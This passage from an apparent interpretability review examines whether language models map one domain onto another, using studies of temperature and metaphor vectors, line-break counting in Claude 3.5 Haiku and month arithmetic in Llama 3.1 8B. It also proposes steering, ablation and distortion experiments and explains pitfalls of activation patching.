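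Cowley and colleagues also compared five professions, each with the same six roles. For example, the doctor, patient and clinic in medicine correspond to the lawyer, client and law firm in law. Of the ten pairs of professions, only medicine with dentistry and law with teaching matched significantly. Medicine and law had a correlation of 0.84, but the match was not significant because about 15% of shuffled pairings correlated at least as strongly.

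The researchers suggest that the method fails here because the professions are too close together, since a vector from one profession is almost as similar to another profession's vectors as to its own profession's. The test also has little power because it uses only six roles. Still, the result is a problem for the mapping account, because this example is the closest to Gentner's idea of an analogy, in which the same relations hold between different objects.

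The directions were more alike here than in any other test. Matching steps in different professions had cosine similarities from 0.25 to 0.55 at layer 10, and all ten pairs exceeded their chance level. The step from doctor to patient therefore partly resembles the step from lawyer to client, as in the word-vector analogies. Perhaps the network uses shared directions for closely related subjects but only arranges distant ones similarly.

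Comparing moves rather than the concepts' vectors themselves also affects the results. When Cowley and colleagues compared the distances between the vectors directly, temperature and importance still matched, but the war and food metaphors didn't match at any layer of Gemma. They conclude that subtraction removes irrelevant parts of the meaning and leaves the part the analogy is about.

That is plausible, but moves contain no extra information. The dot product of two moves is a sum of four dot products between vectors, with plus and minus signs:

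(b − a)·(d − c) = b·d − b·c − a·d + a·c.

Both methods therefore start from the same numbers but weight them differently. A match that appears under only one weighting is less reliable than one that appears under both.

### What else could produce the match

Cowley and colleagues think networks arrange related domains alike because comparing them then takes little computation. The water words have to be comparable with temperatures, and presumably with many other subjects, such as weather or cooking. Meeting all these requirements at once could bend the arrangement, which would help explain why feature manifolds curve through more dimensions than they seem to need.

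The translation studies show that a match can arise without any such benefit. The English and Spanish vectors came from separate training runs, and neither model had to compare words across the two languages. Their arrangements matched because the English and Spanish texts used words in similar ways.

The match can disappear when the texts or the training algorithms differ, even though the facts about the world stay the same. Conneau and colleagues translated 45.1% of words correctly from English to Italian with vectors from general web text, but 66.2% with vectors from Wikipedia. They attribute most of the gain to the change of text, and suggest that words occur together in similar patterns in different language editions of Wikipedia. Søgaard and colleagues found that the accuracy of translation between English and Spanish without a dictionary fell almost to zero when one set of vectors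 came from parliamentary debates and the other from medical documents. Accuracy also fell to zero when they trained the two sets of vectors with different algorithms.

Something similar could explain the water words. People mention boiling water and 100 °C when writing about kettles, cooking and burns, and icy water and 1 °C when writing about winter. This explanation is even more plausible for the metaphors, because English speakers talk about attacking and defending arguments. Even if such phrases are kept out of the texts used to make the steering vectors, they remain in the model's training data.

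The scenes written for the study may also contribute to the correlations. The correlation for Celsius was already 0.56 in layer 0, where the model has done little processing, and peaked at 0.65 in layer 5. Each vector is an average over whole passages, so at layer 0 it probably reflects mostly which words the passages contain. A scene with icy water might mention gloves, and one with hot water might mention a kettle. OLMo and Qwen don't provide an independent check, because the researchers used the same passages for all three models.

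For importance and size, Cowley and colleagues gave the language model that wrote the passages each word's neighbours on its scale. For "small", they told it that "tiny" and "medium-sized" were close but not the same. They added this because the model had been describing both "sizable" and "colossal" things as "massive". The instructions for each scale didn't mention the other, but they may have helped to put both sets of vectors in order.

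Any two ordered scales might match to some degree. If both sets of vectors lie along gently bending curves, moves between nearby items will be similar in both, and moves at opposite ends will differ. The water words might match house numbers or prices just as well as they match temperatures. Shuffling the labels can't rule this out, because it compares the right order only with scrambled orders. We would need to know how well the water words match a scale unrelated to heat.

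For war and food, the pairs mostly match actions with actions ("cook" with "devise"), things with things ("recipe" with "method") and qualities with qualities ("fresh" with "novel"). Random shuffling breaks up these categories, so the original pairs could do better than shuffled ones even if the network only separated actions, things and qualities in every domain and didn't represent the metaphor. A stricter test would shuffle actions only with other actions, but with so few pairs it would have even less statistical power.

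These objections apply more to the explanation than to the match, which is well supported for temperature, size and war. Cowley and colleagues also chose every correspondence by hand and tested only random alternatives, because trying every pairing would have taken too much computing power. They didn't test whether the model uses the match.

### Do different networks converge?

If facts about the world are enough to produce matching arrangements, networks with very different training should also develop them. In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, that vision and language models converge on the same statistical model of reality as they become more capable. They found that the similarity between the two kinds of model, measured on images and their matching captions, increased with the models' size and ability.

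Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) showed in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that larger models can look more alike by chance. One common score compares the whole pattern of similarities among the items. Even for two unrelated networks, this score rises with the ratio of dimensions to items. Researchers also tend to compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best score, which gives models with more layers more chances to score high.

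Gröger and colleagues corrected for this by shuffling the captions many times and measuring how far the real score exceeded the shuffled ones. They used 1,024 images with captions and 204 pairs of models. The correction lowered the correlation between the score for the overall pattern and the language model's ability from 0.86 to 0.45. But the correlation stayed at about 0.85 for a score that counts how many of an item's ten nearest neighbours two models share. They therefore proposed an "Aristotelian" version of the hypothesis, in which networks converge on which items are close to each other but not on the distances between them.

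This correction is disputed. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Plato to Aristotle* that correcting the best score over all layers can remove a real trend. For one family of language models, it changed a correlation of 0.68 to −0.85. When they compared fixed layers instead, at the middle or the end of the models, the corrected score still rose with size. They consider it an open question whether the overall pattern converges. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises the more basic doubt that some of the apparent agreement could come from spurious correlations rather than a shared reality.

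Which version is right may not matter much for the water words. They make up a small region of activation space, so agreement among near neighbours could already produce much of the match that Cowley and colleagues found. Even under the weaker, Aristotelian version, unconnected networks come to share part of their arrangement. Two domains inside one network could do so for the same reasons, even if the network never maps one onto the other.

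Cowley and colleagues predict that separate models will agree most about concepts that are far apart but related, such as boiling water and 100 °C, while unrelated concepts can vary from model to model. Nobody has tested this yet. If the prediction is correct, it could mean that models arrange their domains to make related concepts easy to compare. But related concepts also share more facts and appear in more similar texts, so we would expect the same result if each model had learned its domains separately from similar data.

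## Whether networks use such mappings when they compute

Cowley and colleagues found a match between water words and temperatures. To test whether a model relies on a match like this, we need a task that requires the network to relate two domains, and preferably an intervention that changes the answer predictably. Researchers have studied several such tasks, though not always with interventions.

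### A network trained to find counterparts

Minegishi and colleagues built their artificial task, with its two sets of ten invented items, so that the network has to learn a mapping. Each example is a short sequence of tokens. Some contain an item, a relation label and the item the label leads to. Others contain an item, two labels and the item reached by following both. The rest contain an item, a special mapping symbol and the item's counterpart in the other set. The researchers held back a tenth of the two-step examples and a tenth of the counterparts.

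With only ten counterparts, the network had to infer just one in each run, which is a small test. But it also succeeded with 50 items in each set.

The network learned in a consistent order. It first memorised the training examples, then learned to combine steps that it had seen only separately, and inferred the missing counterparts last. This last ability was also much easier to disrupt:

- **Weight decay**, a setting that shrinks the weights a little at every training step, helped the network find counterparts sooner at strengths of 0.01 and 0.1. At a strength of 1 it never found them, though it could still combine steps.
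- **Width** had no consistent effect. Networks with 64 dimensions almost never succeeded, those with 128 or 256 did so more often, and those with 512 found the task harder again. Deeper networks also struggled until the researchers adjusted the learning rate.
- **Missing or mismatched relations** made the counterparts harder to infer. The network failed when too many relations were missing, and did steadily worse as the researchers replaced more of the second set's labels with random ones.

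With 1,000 relation labels, the network learned to infer counterparts and then lost the ability as training continued. So a network can learn the relations in two domains very well and still be unable to map one domain onto the other, even when their structures match in the training data.

### Closeness and preserved relations

The network has one layer and one attention head, so its method can be quite simple. The final prediction comes from the position of the mapping symbol, where the residual stream starts out as the symbol's own vector, f. The head attends to the source item and adds information about it. If the head copies the item's vector roughly unchanged, the result is source + f. The network will then give the right answer if

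target ≈ source + f.

During training, attention from the mapping symbol to the source item tended to rise before the network's accuracy did. The cosine similarity between f and the step from source to target rose along with accuracy. The researchers also tracked the Dirichlet energy of the items' vectors, which fell substantially before accuracy improved:

E = Σᵢⱼ Aᵢⱼ ‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖².

Here hᵢ is the vector for item i, and Aᵢⱼ is 1 if items i and j are counterparts and 0 otherwise. The energy is therefore the sum of the squared distances between counterparts, with each pair counted twice.

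The energy measures only how close items are to their counterparts, so it can be large when the two arrangements match perfectly and small when they don't match at all. Suppose three items are at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 2), and their counterparts are at (5, 0), (6, 0) and (5, 2). The second set is the first set moved five units to the right, and the energy is 2 × (25 + 25 + 25) = 150. If all three counterparts were at (0, 1) instead, the second set would have no internal structure, but the energy would be only 2 × (1 + 2 + 1) = 8.

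Counterparts might also move closer together because they appear next to the same labels, a reason unrelated to the mapping symbol. Each set has 90 ordered pairs of items and there are 10,000 labels, so most labels in use belong to one pair in the first set and the corresponding pair in the second. Networks tend to give similar vectors to tokens that appear in similar contexts.

A high cosine similarity with f doesn't show that adding f takes each item to its own counterpart, either. Suppose two items are at (0, 1) and (0, −1), and their counterparts are at (10, −1) and (10, 1). The steps from the items to their counterparts are (10, −2) and (10, 2), and both have a cosine similarity of 0.98 with f = (10, 0). But adding f to the first item gives (10, 1), which is the second item's counterpart. A large gap between the two sets can make all the steps point in nearly the same direction, even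 if the order within one set is reversed.

The measurements are better evidence when combined with the network's correct answers on held-out items, since adding f wouldn't produce those answers if the order were wrong. Addition is also a natural method for a network this small. But the evidence is mostly correlational, and Minegishi and colleagues leave experiments such as patching to future work.

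### Looking for the same signs in Gemma 2

The researchers then gave a similar problem to Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. In the prompt, relation a linked item 1 to item 2 and item 6 to item 4, while relation b linked item 1 to item 3 and item 6 to item 7. The prompt then stated that item 1 corresponds to item 6 and asked for the counterpart of item 3. The answer is item 7, because relation b links item 6 to item 7 just as it links item 1 to item 3.

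The smaller model gave 7 a probability of 0.74, but this depended on how the researchers wrote the problem. In the notation of the artificial task, 7 had a probability of 0.27 and the wrong answer 6 had 0.41. When the researchers removed the markers around each item number, the probability of 7 fell to 0.09.

To see how the answer developed, the researchers converted each layer's vector into word scores as if it came from the final layer. In both models, the Dirichlet energy fell in the later layers while the probability of the right answer rose. The larger model showed a similar pattern on 868 multiple-choice analogies in ordinary language.

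These results are weaker evidence than those from the trained network. Many things change from layer to layer, so the energy and the answer could change in the same layers without one causing the other. The researchers also didn't alter the alignment to see whether the answer changed. The Gemma results show that counterparts get closer as the model approaches an answer, but not that it finds the answer by adding a fixed vector.

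### Turning one curve to meet another

The causal evidence is much better for a task that language models learn from ordinary text. Emails and source code often have a maximum line width, so a model predicting such text has to determine when to start a new line. If a line can hold 50 characters and already has 42, another word that needs ten won't fit. The model receives tokens rather than characters, so it has to compute these lengths.

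In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. After layer 1, a linear probe accounted for 98.5% of the variation in the number of characters so far in the line (R² = 0.985). When the researchers averaged the activation vectors for each count from 1 to 150, the averages formed a twisting curve, and it took six dimensions to capture 95% of their variation. A linear probe can predict the count well from a single direction if the curve rises fairly steadily along it, even though the model also uses the other dimensions.

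The model represents the line width on another curve, at the tokens that mark the ends of earlier lines. To detect the end of the current line, it has to compare a point on one curve with a point on the other. Attention heads do this by rotating the first curve to line up with the second.

For a simplified version of how this could work, suppose a count of i characters is at an angle of 2i degrees on a circle in one plane, and a line width of k is at 2k degrees on a circle in another plane at right angles to the first. The dot product of any count and any width is then zero, so it can't be used to compare them. An attention head can bring both circles into the same plane and rotate the counts forward by 10 degrees. The dot product then becomes the cosine of 2(k − i) − 10 degrees, which is largest when five characters remain, whatever the line width.

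This wouldn't work if each quantity were represented by a single number, because a dot product would multiply the two numbers. The product is 2,250 for 45 characters in a line of 50, but 11,250 for 75 characters in a line of 150, even though the second line is only half full.

A plain circle isn't very precise, though. In our example, the dot product is 1 when five characters remain and still 0.94 when 15 remain. A curve that bends through more dimensions can separate nearby counts better. The model also uses several heads that rotate the counts by different amounts. One of these heads alone would respond similarly to 5 and 17 remaining characters, but the heads' combined output distinguishes the whole range. Later layers compare the remaining space with the length of the next word.

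### How good the causal evidence is

Gurnee and colleagues tested whether the model uses its character count by ablating the subspace that represents it in an early layer. This made the model's predictions much worse only when the next token was a line break. They compared this with ablating random subspaces of the same size.

In a more precise test, the researchers used a line with 42 characters so far. They subtracted the average vector for the true count and added the average vector for a different count, in three early layers and at the last two tokens. Changing only the six dimensions that represent the count was enough to change whether the model predicted a line break. Altering the model's estimate of the remaining characters, which lies mainly in two dimensions, could also change the prediction.

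The researchers then used what they knew about the heads to interfere with the model's predictions. Some heads that normally attend to the previous line break also attend to "@@", a marker in listings of code changes. Inserting "@@" into ordinary prose, without changing the line's length, drew these heads' attention away from the line break and disrupted the prediction of the next one. The researchers tried 180 two-character sequences in total. Most had a moderate effect, while a few, mostly related to code, had a large one. Sequences that drew more attention away from the line break also tended to disrupt the prediction more.

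These interventions all change the quantities that the model compares, the result of the comparison, or where the heads attend. The evidence for the rotation itself comes mostly from the weights. When the researchers multiplied the vectors for counts and widths by the matrices of one of these heads, the two curves lined up with a small offset. The matrices of a random head in the same layer didn't line them up this way. This is strong evidence that the weights contain a map that the model uses, but a more direct test would be to alter the rotation and check whether the line breaks move as predicted.

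This is a map in the weights, one of the four grades of mapping described earlier. But it connects two measurements of the same thing, since both curves represent numbers of characters. It is more like a conversion between Celsius and Fahrenheit than an analogy between argument and war. The study shows that a network can keep comparable quantities on separate curves and map between them, but not that it maps between distant subjects in this way.

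### Line breaks in open models

Claude's weights aren't public, so other researchers have looked for similar curves in open-weight models. The broadest attempt, T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026), used 1,000 documents with a line width of 150 characters. The table gives the highest R² of a linear probe for the character count, the layer where it occurred, and how much of the variation among the average vectors was in their three main dimensions.

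| Model | Best R² | Layer | Three main dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.868 | 11 | 93.9% |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.852 | 5 | 95.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.791 | 5 | 97.1% |
| Pythia 410M | 0.724 | 6 | 97.4% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.491 | 18 | 98.2% |
| GPT-2 | 0.363 | 6 | 78.8% |

In the stronger models, the counts lay in order along smooth curves, but three dimensions captured most of the variation, compared with six in Claude. The probes also worked best in later layers than they did in Claude. Line width might explain some of these differences, because the two studies used different widths and Gurnee and colleagues averaged over many.

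Size alone didn't determine whether a model could place line breaks correctly. The largest GPT-2 model got 19.7% of them right, while the smaller Pythia 410M got 63.8%. T-Tech suggests that the amount of formatted text in the training data matters more. The probe's fit was also an imperfect guide to ability. The Gemma 3 models placed between 63.9% and 75.1% of the breaks correctly, even though the probe's R² was low for the 4-billion-parameter version.

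These results reproduce the curve but not the mapping, because T-Tech didn't test whether attention heads rotate one curve onto another. T-Tech describes its probing results as correlational. Every document had the same line width, so the experiment couldn't show how a model compares the count with different widths.

### Six months after August

Months resemble numbers less closely than line widths resemble character counts. Language models arrange days and months in circles, and changing a day's position on its circle changes the answer to a question about adding days. It remained unclear whether the models calculate the answer by rotating around the circle.

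In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B uses a different method. When asked what month is six months after August, it treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14 and converts 14 to February. It does the same with hours and, less clearly, days of the week.

The model's mistakes suggest that it represents where each cycle begins and ends. On a circle, going from November to March is no harder than going from January to May, but the model answered every question about months correctly when the sum was 12 or less, and only 55% correctly when it was higher. For hours, accuracy fell from 100% to 60.6% when the answer went past the end of the day.

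To find where the addition happens, the researchers trained small subspaces whose contents they could swap between prompts. For example, putting the representation of "October" from one prompt into "two months after April" should make the model answer "December". At the last token, swapping the month or the number to add worked well just before the feed-forward part of layer 18. Just after it, those swaps worked much less well, but swapping the answer now worked.

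The researchers have a lot of freedom when they search for subspaces, so success within one task could partly reflect how they trained the subspace. Swapping between tasks is a stronger test, because they trained each subspace on only one task. If the model treats August as 8, its internal result for "six months after August" should be interchangeable with its result for "6 + 8".

- **From numbers to months.** When the researchers copied the result of "6 + 8" into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February". Such transfers into months, days and hours produced the predicted answer at least 40% of the time. For months, they worked about as well as asking the model directly.
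- **From months to numbers.** When they copied the result for "six months after August" into an addition problem, the model tended to answer 14. It gave the predicted sum, or that sum plus 100, more than 60% of the time, and never answered with a month.

The second transfer also distinguished questions with the same answer but different sums. "March" can come from a sum of 3 or 15, and the model gave a different number in each case. A representation that contained only March's position on the circle couldn't produce this difference. When the model answered a question about months incorrectly, the transfer still gave the right sum 63% of the time (for "twenty months after October", the right sum is 30). Many errors therefore seem to come from converting the sum back to a month.

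### The neurons that add

Feucht and colleagues traced much of the addition to 28 neurons, about 0.2% of those in layer 18's feed-forward part. They tested this by setting the 28 neurons' activations to zero, and then by keeping these 28 and zeroing the rest in that part of the layer. The table gives the model's accuracy for additions of up to one full cycle, and for ordinary sums of numbers from 1 to 100.

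| Task | Normal | Without the 28 | With only the 28 | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Days | 91.8% | 40.8% | 89.8% | 14.3% |
| Months | 81.3% | 36.8% | 77.8% | 8.3% |
| Hours | 93.1% | 50.7% | 80.6% | 4.2% |
| Numbers | 94.6% | 24.1% | 86.4% | 0.5% |

The same neurons therefore matter for all four tasks. The model still did better than chance without them, so other components must also contribute. The neurons also mattered for rephrased questions, although the model was often poor at these. For example, it was right only 18.8% of the time when asked in which month a pregnant woman would give birth.

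The neurons fall into groups that respond in cycles of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100. We would expect these cycles for ordinary decimal numbers, and none matches the 7 days of a week, the 12 months of a year or the 24 hours of a day. For "four hours after 18:00", one group indicates that the answer is even, while others indicate its remainder after division by 5, 10 and 20. Together, they point to 22. One neuron in the cycle of 10 responds similarly to "seven months after June", "seven hours after 06:00" and "seventeen hours after 16:00". In all three, the numbers being added end in 7 and 6, counting June as 6.

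A feed-forward layer with an ordinary ReLU can only approximate the multiplication that adding angles requires. In Llama's feed-forward layers, however, each neuron multiplies two values computed from its input. For the questions about hours, 17 of the 28 neurons compute one value mostly from the starting hour and the other mostly from the number of hours to add, which gives the model a direct way to combine the two.

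The researchers also trained probes to read the cycles from ordinary sums, then used them to change the results for months, days and hours. On average, this moved the answers towards the chosen values. But the changes had to be ten times the normal strength and still failed on some prompts, so these cycles probably don't contain everything that later layers use.

### Conversion or a shared format

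This is good evidence for the shared machinery described earlier. The model uses the same small group of neurons for numbers and months, and intermediate results from either can be used in the other. Claude 3.5 Haiku's addition features, which were also active for journal citations, suggested something similar, but the evidence here is stronger because results were transferred directly between tasks.

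It is less clear whether the model *maps* August to 8. August's vector might already include the number 8 in the same format as ordinary numbers, alongside its position on the circle of months. A shared subspace would then explain the result, because the neurons could read the number directly without a separate conversion. The subspaces for the starting item in different tasks overlap more than expected by chance, especially around layer 18. But this overlap doesn't show whether the model converts the month to a number before the addition or has stored it as one all along.

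The conversion from the sum back to a month is easier to establish, because a sum of 14 has to become "February". Feucht and colleagues show that the model does this but not how. The model was poor at problems that explicitly asked for a remainder after dividing by 7, 12 or 24, so it probably doesn't use a general procedure for remainders. At the last token, the researchers couldn't reliably find the answer's position on the circle until layers 22 to 25, well after the addition. So the model could represent the question and the answer partly on the circle but do the addition elsewhere.

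The explanation fits days of the week less well. When the researchers transferred results from days to numbers, the sums were too high by four, as if Monday were 5 instead of 1. They assumed the same shift when transferring in the other direction. But when they changed the cycles directly, the results were most consistent if Saturday was 0, which would make Monday 2. They say they don't understand how the model numbers the days. The effect of removing the neurons is good evidence that the model uses addition for days too, but it is uncertain exactly which number corresponds to each day. The study covers only one model and only questions that involve counting forward.

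### Why some domains share an offset

If a mapping is a shared offset, corresponding steps in the two domains must be parallel. The trained analogy network seems to come close, but Cowley and colleagues found that corresponding steps were nearly perpendicular for temperature and only slightly related for metaphors. This contrast is probably less sharp than it looks, because the studies measured different things. Minegishi and colleagues compared steps *between* the two sets with the vector f, and our example with the reversed counterparts showed that a large gap between sets can make such steps look alike. Cowley and colleagues removed that gap by comparing steps *within* one domain with the corresponding steps in the other.

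Still, there are good reasons to expect a real difference between the artificial task and ordinary text. The most obvious is that the artificial task uses the same mapping symbol to request every counterpart, and this symbol contributes the same vector each time. A one-layer network can easily get the answer by adding that vector to the source item. Ordinary text has no single word that reliably marks a request for the temperature of any kind of water, and certainly none for the military equivalent of a piece of evidence.

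But the symbol can't be essential to learning the correspondence. Minegishi and colleagues also trained a network without it, giving the network three items from the first set and two from the second and asking for the missing counterpart. The network could still learn the task, though the task was harder and accuracy levelled off at a lower value. They report accuracy for this version but not whether its two sets shared an offset, so we can't separate the effect of the symbol from the effect of the matching relations.

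The relation labels could produce an offset by themselves, since both sets use the same ones. Suppose that the network also applies a relation by adding a vector r. If r leads from item x to item y, and also from their counterparts x′ to y′, then

y ≈ x + r and y′ ≈ x′ + r.

Subtracting one from the other gives y′ − y ≈ x′ − x, so both items have roughly the same offset from their counterparts. Adding a vector for each relation is a possible explanation, but the measurements don't establish that the network does this. In ordinary text, "warmer" can describe both water and temperatures, but it doesn't specify how far to move. The step from icy to boiling water need not be the same vector as the step from 1 °C to 100 °C.

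The invented items also have no properties apart from their relations, while the water words have many. The network may have to relate the water words to several subjects at once, which could make their arrangement differ from that of the temperatures. In the artificial task, random changes to the second set's relations made counterparts harder to infer, so even small differences can matter.

A language model also depends less on a shared offset, because it can map between domains in other ways. Claude rotates one curve onto another to compare character counts with line widths, and Llama uses the same neurons to add months and numbers. Either method can work even when corresponding steps are perpendicular in the residual stream. The low similarities that Cowley and colleagues found are therefore evidence against a shared offset, but not against a map in the weights.

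The calendar results suggest that explicit pairings in the training data may matter too. Dates regularly give months as numbers, so a model has many chances to learn that August is the eighth month. Days of the week have no equally standard numbering, and Feucht and colleagues suggest that this may be why their correspondence with numbers is so irregular. Similarly, text often states that water boils at 100 °C but rarely pairs weapons with evidence so directly. If networks learn usable maps mainly from explicit pairings, they should be more likely to have one for temperature than for "argument is war".

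## Experiments that could tell the three accounts apart

Most experiments so far had other purposes, so their results often fit more than one account. To tell the accounts apart for "warmer than", we need strict versions that make different predictions. In the strict vector account, a single "warmer" direction carries the temperature of every item in every domain. In the strict subcircuit account, a single routine makes all the comparisons, however the network stores the items. In the strict mapping account, the network can compare only Celsius numbers directly, so it must first convert words about water into numbers.

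| Test | Vector | Subcircuit | Mapping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steer temperatures with the "warmer" direction from water words | Works as well as on water words | Works only where the routine holds both domains in one format | Fails unless the map converts the direction first |
| Ablate components that matter for water words | Removing the direction breaks every domain | Removing the routine breaks every domain | Removing the map breaks water words but not numbers |
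| Distort the arrangement of the water words | No effect if readings along the direction stay the same | No effect if the routine's inputs stay the same | Water words get the wrong temperatures |
| Teach a new fact in one domain | Spreads in both directions | Only changes to the routine spread | Spreads from numbers to water words, not back |
| Watch training | Each domain improves as it lines up with the direction | All domains improve when the routine forms | Arrangements match first, then water comparisons improve |

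### Steering and ablation

For the steering test, we could add the vector from icy to boiling water to the model's activations at "15 °C", then ask whether 15 °C or 35 °C is warmer. The model should answer "first" or "second", so that a vector that only makes words for heat more likely doesn't look like a success.

The earlier example with four kinds of water shows why the mapping account predicts failure. The step from icy to boiling water was (6, 5), and a quarter turn carried the water words roughly onto the temperatures. Adding (6, 5) to 1 °C, at (0, 1), gives (6, 6), which is far from every temperature. Turning the step first gives (−5, 6), and adding that to 1 °C gives (−5, 7), which is close to 100 °C at (−6, 6). Researchers would have to estimate the turn from other items, because estimating it from these would build the result into the test.

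Cowley and colleagues found an average cosine similarity of 0.07 between matching steps. If the model read temperature along these steps, a water step would move a temperature only 7% as far as a temperature step of the same length. But it may read temperature along some other direction, so measuring the angle can't replace the experiment. Sakata and colleagues did intervene across domains, using the relation "is a kind of" instead of "warmer than", and the interventions mostly failed. Failure alone doesn't show a network lacks a general concept, since the concept could be tacit in the routine.

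In the ablation test, the subcircuit and mapping accounts differ mainly in which domains they predict will be damaged. If all domains share one subcircuit, removing it should break comparisons in all of them. If the model compares water words by converting them into numbers, removing the conversion should break comparisons between kinds of water but leave "is 35 more than 15?" intact. The vector account makes no firm prediction about the effect of removing particular components, because different attention heads could read the same direction in different domains.

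Feucht and colleagues removed 28 neurons from Llama 3.1 8B, and accuracy fell for days, months, hours and plain numbers. This supports a shared routine, but the mapping account also predicts it, because a model that converts months into numbers would then use the same neurons for both. To separate the two accounts, researchers would have to find the conversion and remove only that. They would also need control questions, such as which of two words is longer, because removing something the model needs for every answer would also lower accuracy in all four domains.

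### Distorting an arrangement

The distortion test checks whether the network depends on the arrangement of the items or only on being able to identify each one. Suppose we move boiling water from (7, 5) to (7, −2) in the same example. The four water vectors are still distinct, so a new probe could identify each of them. Their first coordinates haven't changed, so if the network reads warmth from that coordinate, its answers should stay the same. But if it uses the quarter turn, boiling water now maps to (2, 7), where the nearest temperature is 35 °C.

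A cleaner version would rotate all the water vectors together, in dimensions perpendicular to the suspected "warmer" direction. This would preserve each vector's position along that direction and the vectors' arrangement relative to one another, so the rank correlation that Cowley and colleagues use wouldn't change. But a fixed map in the weights would send the words to the wrong places. A matching arrangement is therefore not enough for a network to use, because the vectors must also match under the network's own map.

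The closest experiments follow a network's geometry rather than distort it. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Daniel Wurgaft and colleagues replaced activation vectors at layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B with points on a path from one answer to another, such as from Tuesday to Friday. Along the fitted curve, the model's most likely answer moved through the days in order. Along a straight path, it jumped between non-adjacent days, and near the middle of the path, unrelated words sometimes became more likely than any day.

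They also measured how far the model's probabilities strayed from those it gives without intervention. For weekdays, the total deviation was 0.34 along the curve and 0.93 along the straight line; for months, it was 0.36 and 1.09. In the reverse experiment, they started with a natural sequence of output probabilities and searched for activation vectors that would produce it. The vectors they found for weekdays followed the curve fairly well (R² = 0.77, against 0.42 for a straight line).

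This is good causal evidence that the curve matters for the output. But Wurgaft and colleagues averaged late-layer activations by correct answer, so the curve may mostly represent the answer the model is about to give. They also steered within one domain at a time, so the experiments don't test whether one domain's arrangement affects another. Minegishi and colleagues list edits that would test this as future work for their trained analogy network.

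The straight paths also show that a distortion test could mislead, because moving the representation of boiling water off its usual curve could produce strange answers whether or not the model uses a map. A more specific error, such as treating boiling water as 35 °C, would be much harder to explain as general damage.

Another of their experiments suggests a way to distort one arrangement without inserting artificial activations. They gave the model long sequences of arbitrary words generated by a random walk on a 5 × 5 grid, and the words' activation vectors came to form a curved sheet with the same layout. The sheet was slightly distorted because the walk visited the inner squares more often. Researchers could put two such grids in a prompt and try to distort the sheet for one grid by changing how often the walk visits parts of that grid.

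### Teaching a fact and watching training

For the fourth test, we could use only numbers to teach a model that any temperature above 50 °C is "blen", and then ask which kinds of water are blen. On the vector account, the model learns a threshold on the shared direction, so it should classify hot water as blen without further training. Teaching the word with kinds of water should transfer to numbers equally well. On the mapping account, the model converts water words into numbers, so a fact learned about numbers should transfer to water words, but a fact learned about water words should not transfer to numbers.

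On the subcircuit account, the model could learn "blen" without using its comparison routine, so the word may not carry over to other domains. But a change to the routine itself should carry over, so if we trained the model on drinks to say "warmer" only when the difference is at least ten degrees, it should apply the stricter rule to climates too.

A model could also pass this test by recalling that hot water is about 55 °C. A better test would use an invented kind of water whose place the model learns only from comparisons, such as being warmer than warm water and cooler than boiling water. Minegishi and colleagues did something similar when they held back some counterparts during training, but their network only had to name the missing counterpart, not carry a new fact from one domain to the other.

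They also ran a version of the last test. Counterparts moved closer together before the network could infer missing ones, as the mapping account predicts, but this evidence is only correlational. A stronger test would interfere with training, for example by penalising parallel steps in the two domains while allowing their arrangements to match. If comparisons still generalised, the network wouldn't need a shared direction.

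### When a patch creates the effect it measures

Several of these tests require finding the part of an activation vector that carries a concept. A probe isn't enough, because it can find a direction that separates inputs by a property the model never uses. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) cites Ravichander and colleagues (2021) on this problem and gives its own example of a model that uses one direction to make verbs agree with singular or plural subjects, while another direction happens to separate the subjects by gender.

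Patching is supposed to solve this problem, but it can connect parts of a network that are normally unconnected. Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, illustrate this with a tiny network. In a version of it with three hidden units:

- The first unit copies the input x, but nothing reads it.
- The second is always 0, though the output would add twice its value.
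- The third copies x, and the output adds it.

The output is therefore always x, and only the third unit contributes to it. Inputs of 1 and 5 give the hidden vectors (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5). If we patch from the second run into the first along the direction halfway between the first two units, the difference (4, 0, 4) contributes (2, 2, 0). The patched vector is (3, 2, 1) and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as if we had patched the third unit. The patch takes its information from the first unit, which has no effect on the output, and changes the output through the second unit, which is normally zero.

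One check is to repeat the patch using only the part of the direction that can affect the output. In this example, that part is the second unit, which is 0 in both runs, so the effect disappears. Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues replied in 2024 that an intervention isn't necessarily misleading just because it uses directions that can't affect the output.

*Parasite Features* describes a related problem in which neither direction has to be dormant. Suppose one direction separates male from female subjects, and another controls whether the verb is singular or plural. A method that learns its own subspace can combine the two, so that swapping "man" for "woman" changes "is" to "are". The model would then appear to derive the verb's number from the subject's gender. The researchers found such spurious features in real models on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition tasks, even though they allowed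 only linear maps.

The same could easily happen with warmth. Texts about hot water often mention kitchens, and texts about icy water often mention winter, so some direction probably separates the two settings. A learned subspace might connect that direction to another one that makes the model answer with higher numbers. Patching the subspace would then seem to reveal a mapping from water to temperature that the researchers' method had in fact created.

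Even the size of an effect can mislead. Distributed alignment search, a common method, learns a subspace that produces the desired answers when swapped between runs. In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) found that swapping such a subspace often changes the output more than swapping the whole activation vector. On movie reviews, swapping one learned direction near the end of Qwen2.5-0.5B had three times the effect of switching the entire input.

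They prove that, to a first approximation, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole. If the whole vector has an effect of 1 and one direction has an effect of 3, the rest must have an effect of −2. So an unusually large effect doesn't mean that the method has isolated the concept unusually well. Most of the excess disappeared when the researchers trained the subspace to match the effect of switching the input, rather than to produce ever larger effects. Anyone who learns a subspace for these tests should therefore also report the effect of swapping the whole vector.

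### Causal abstraction and maps that do all the work

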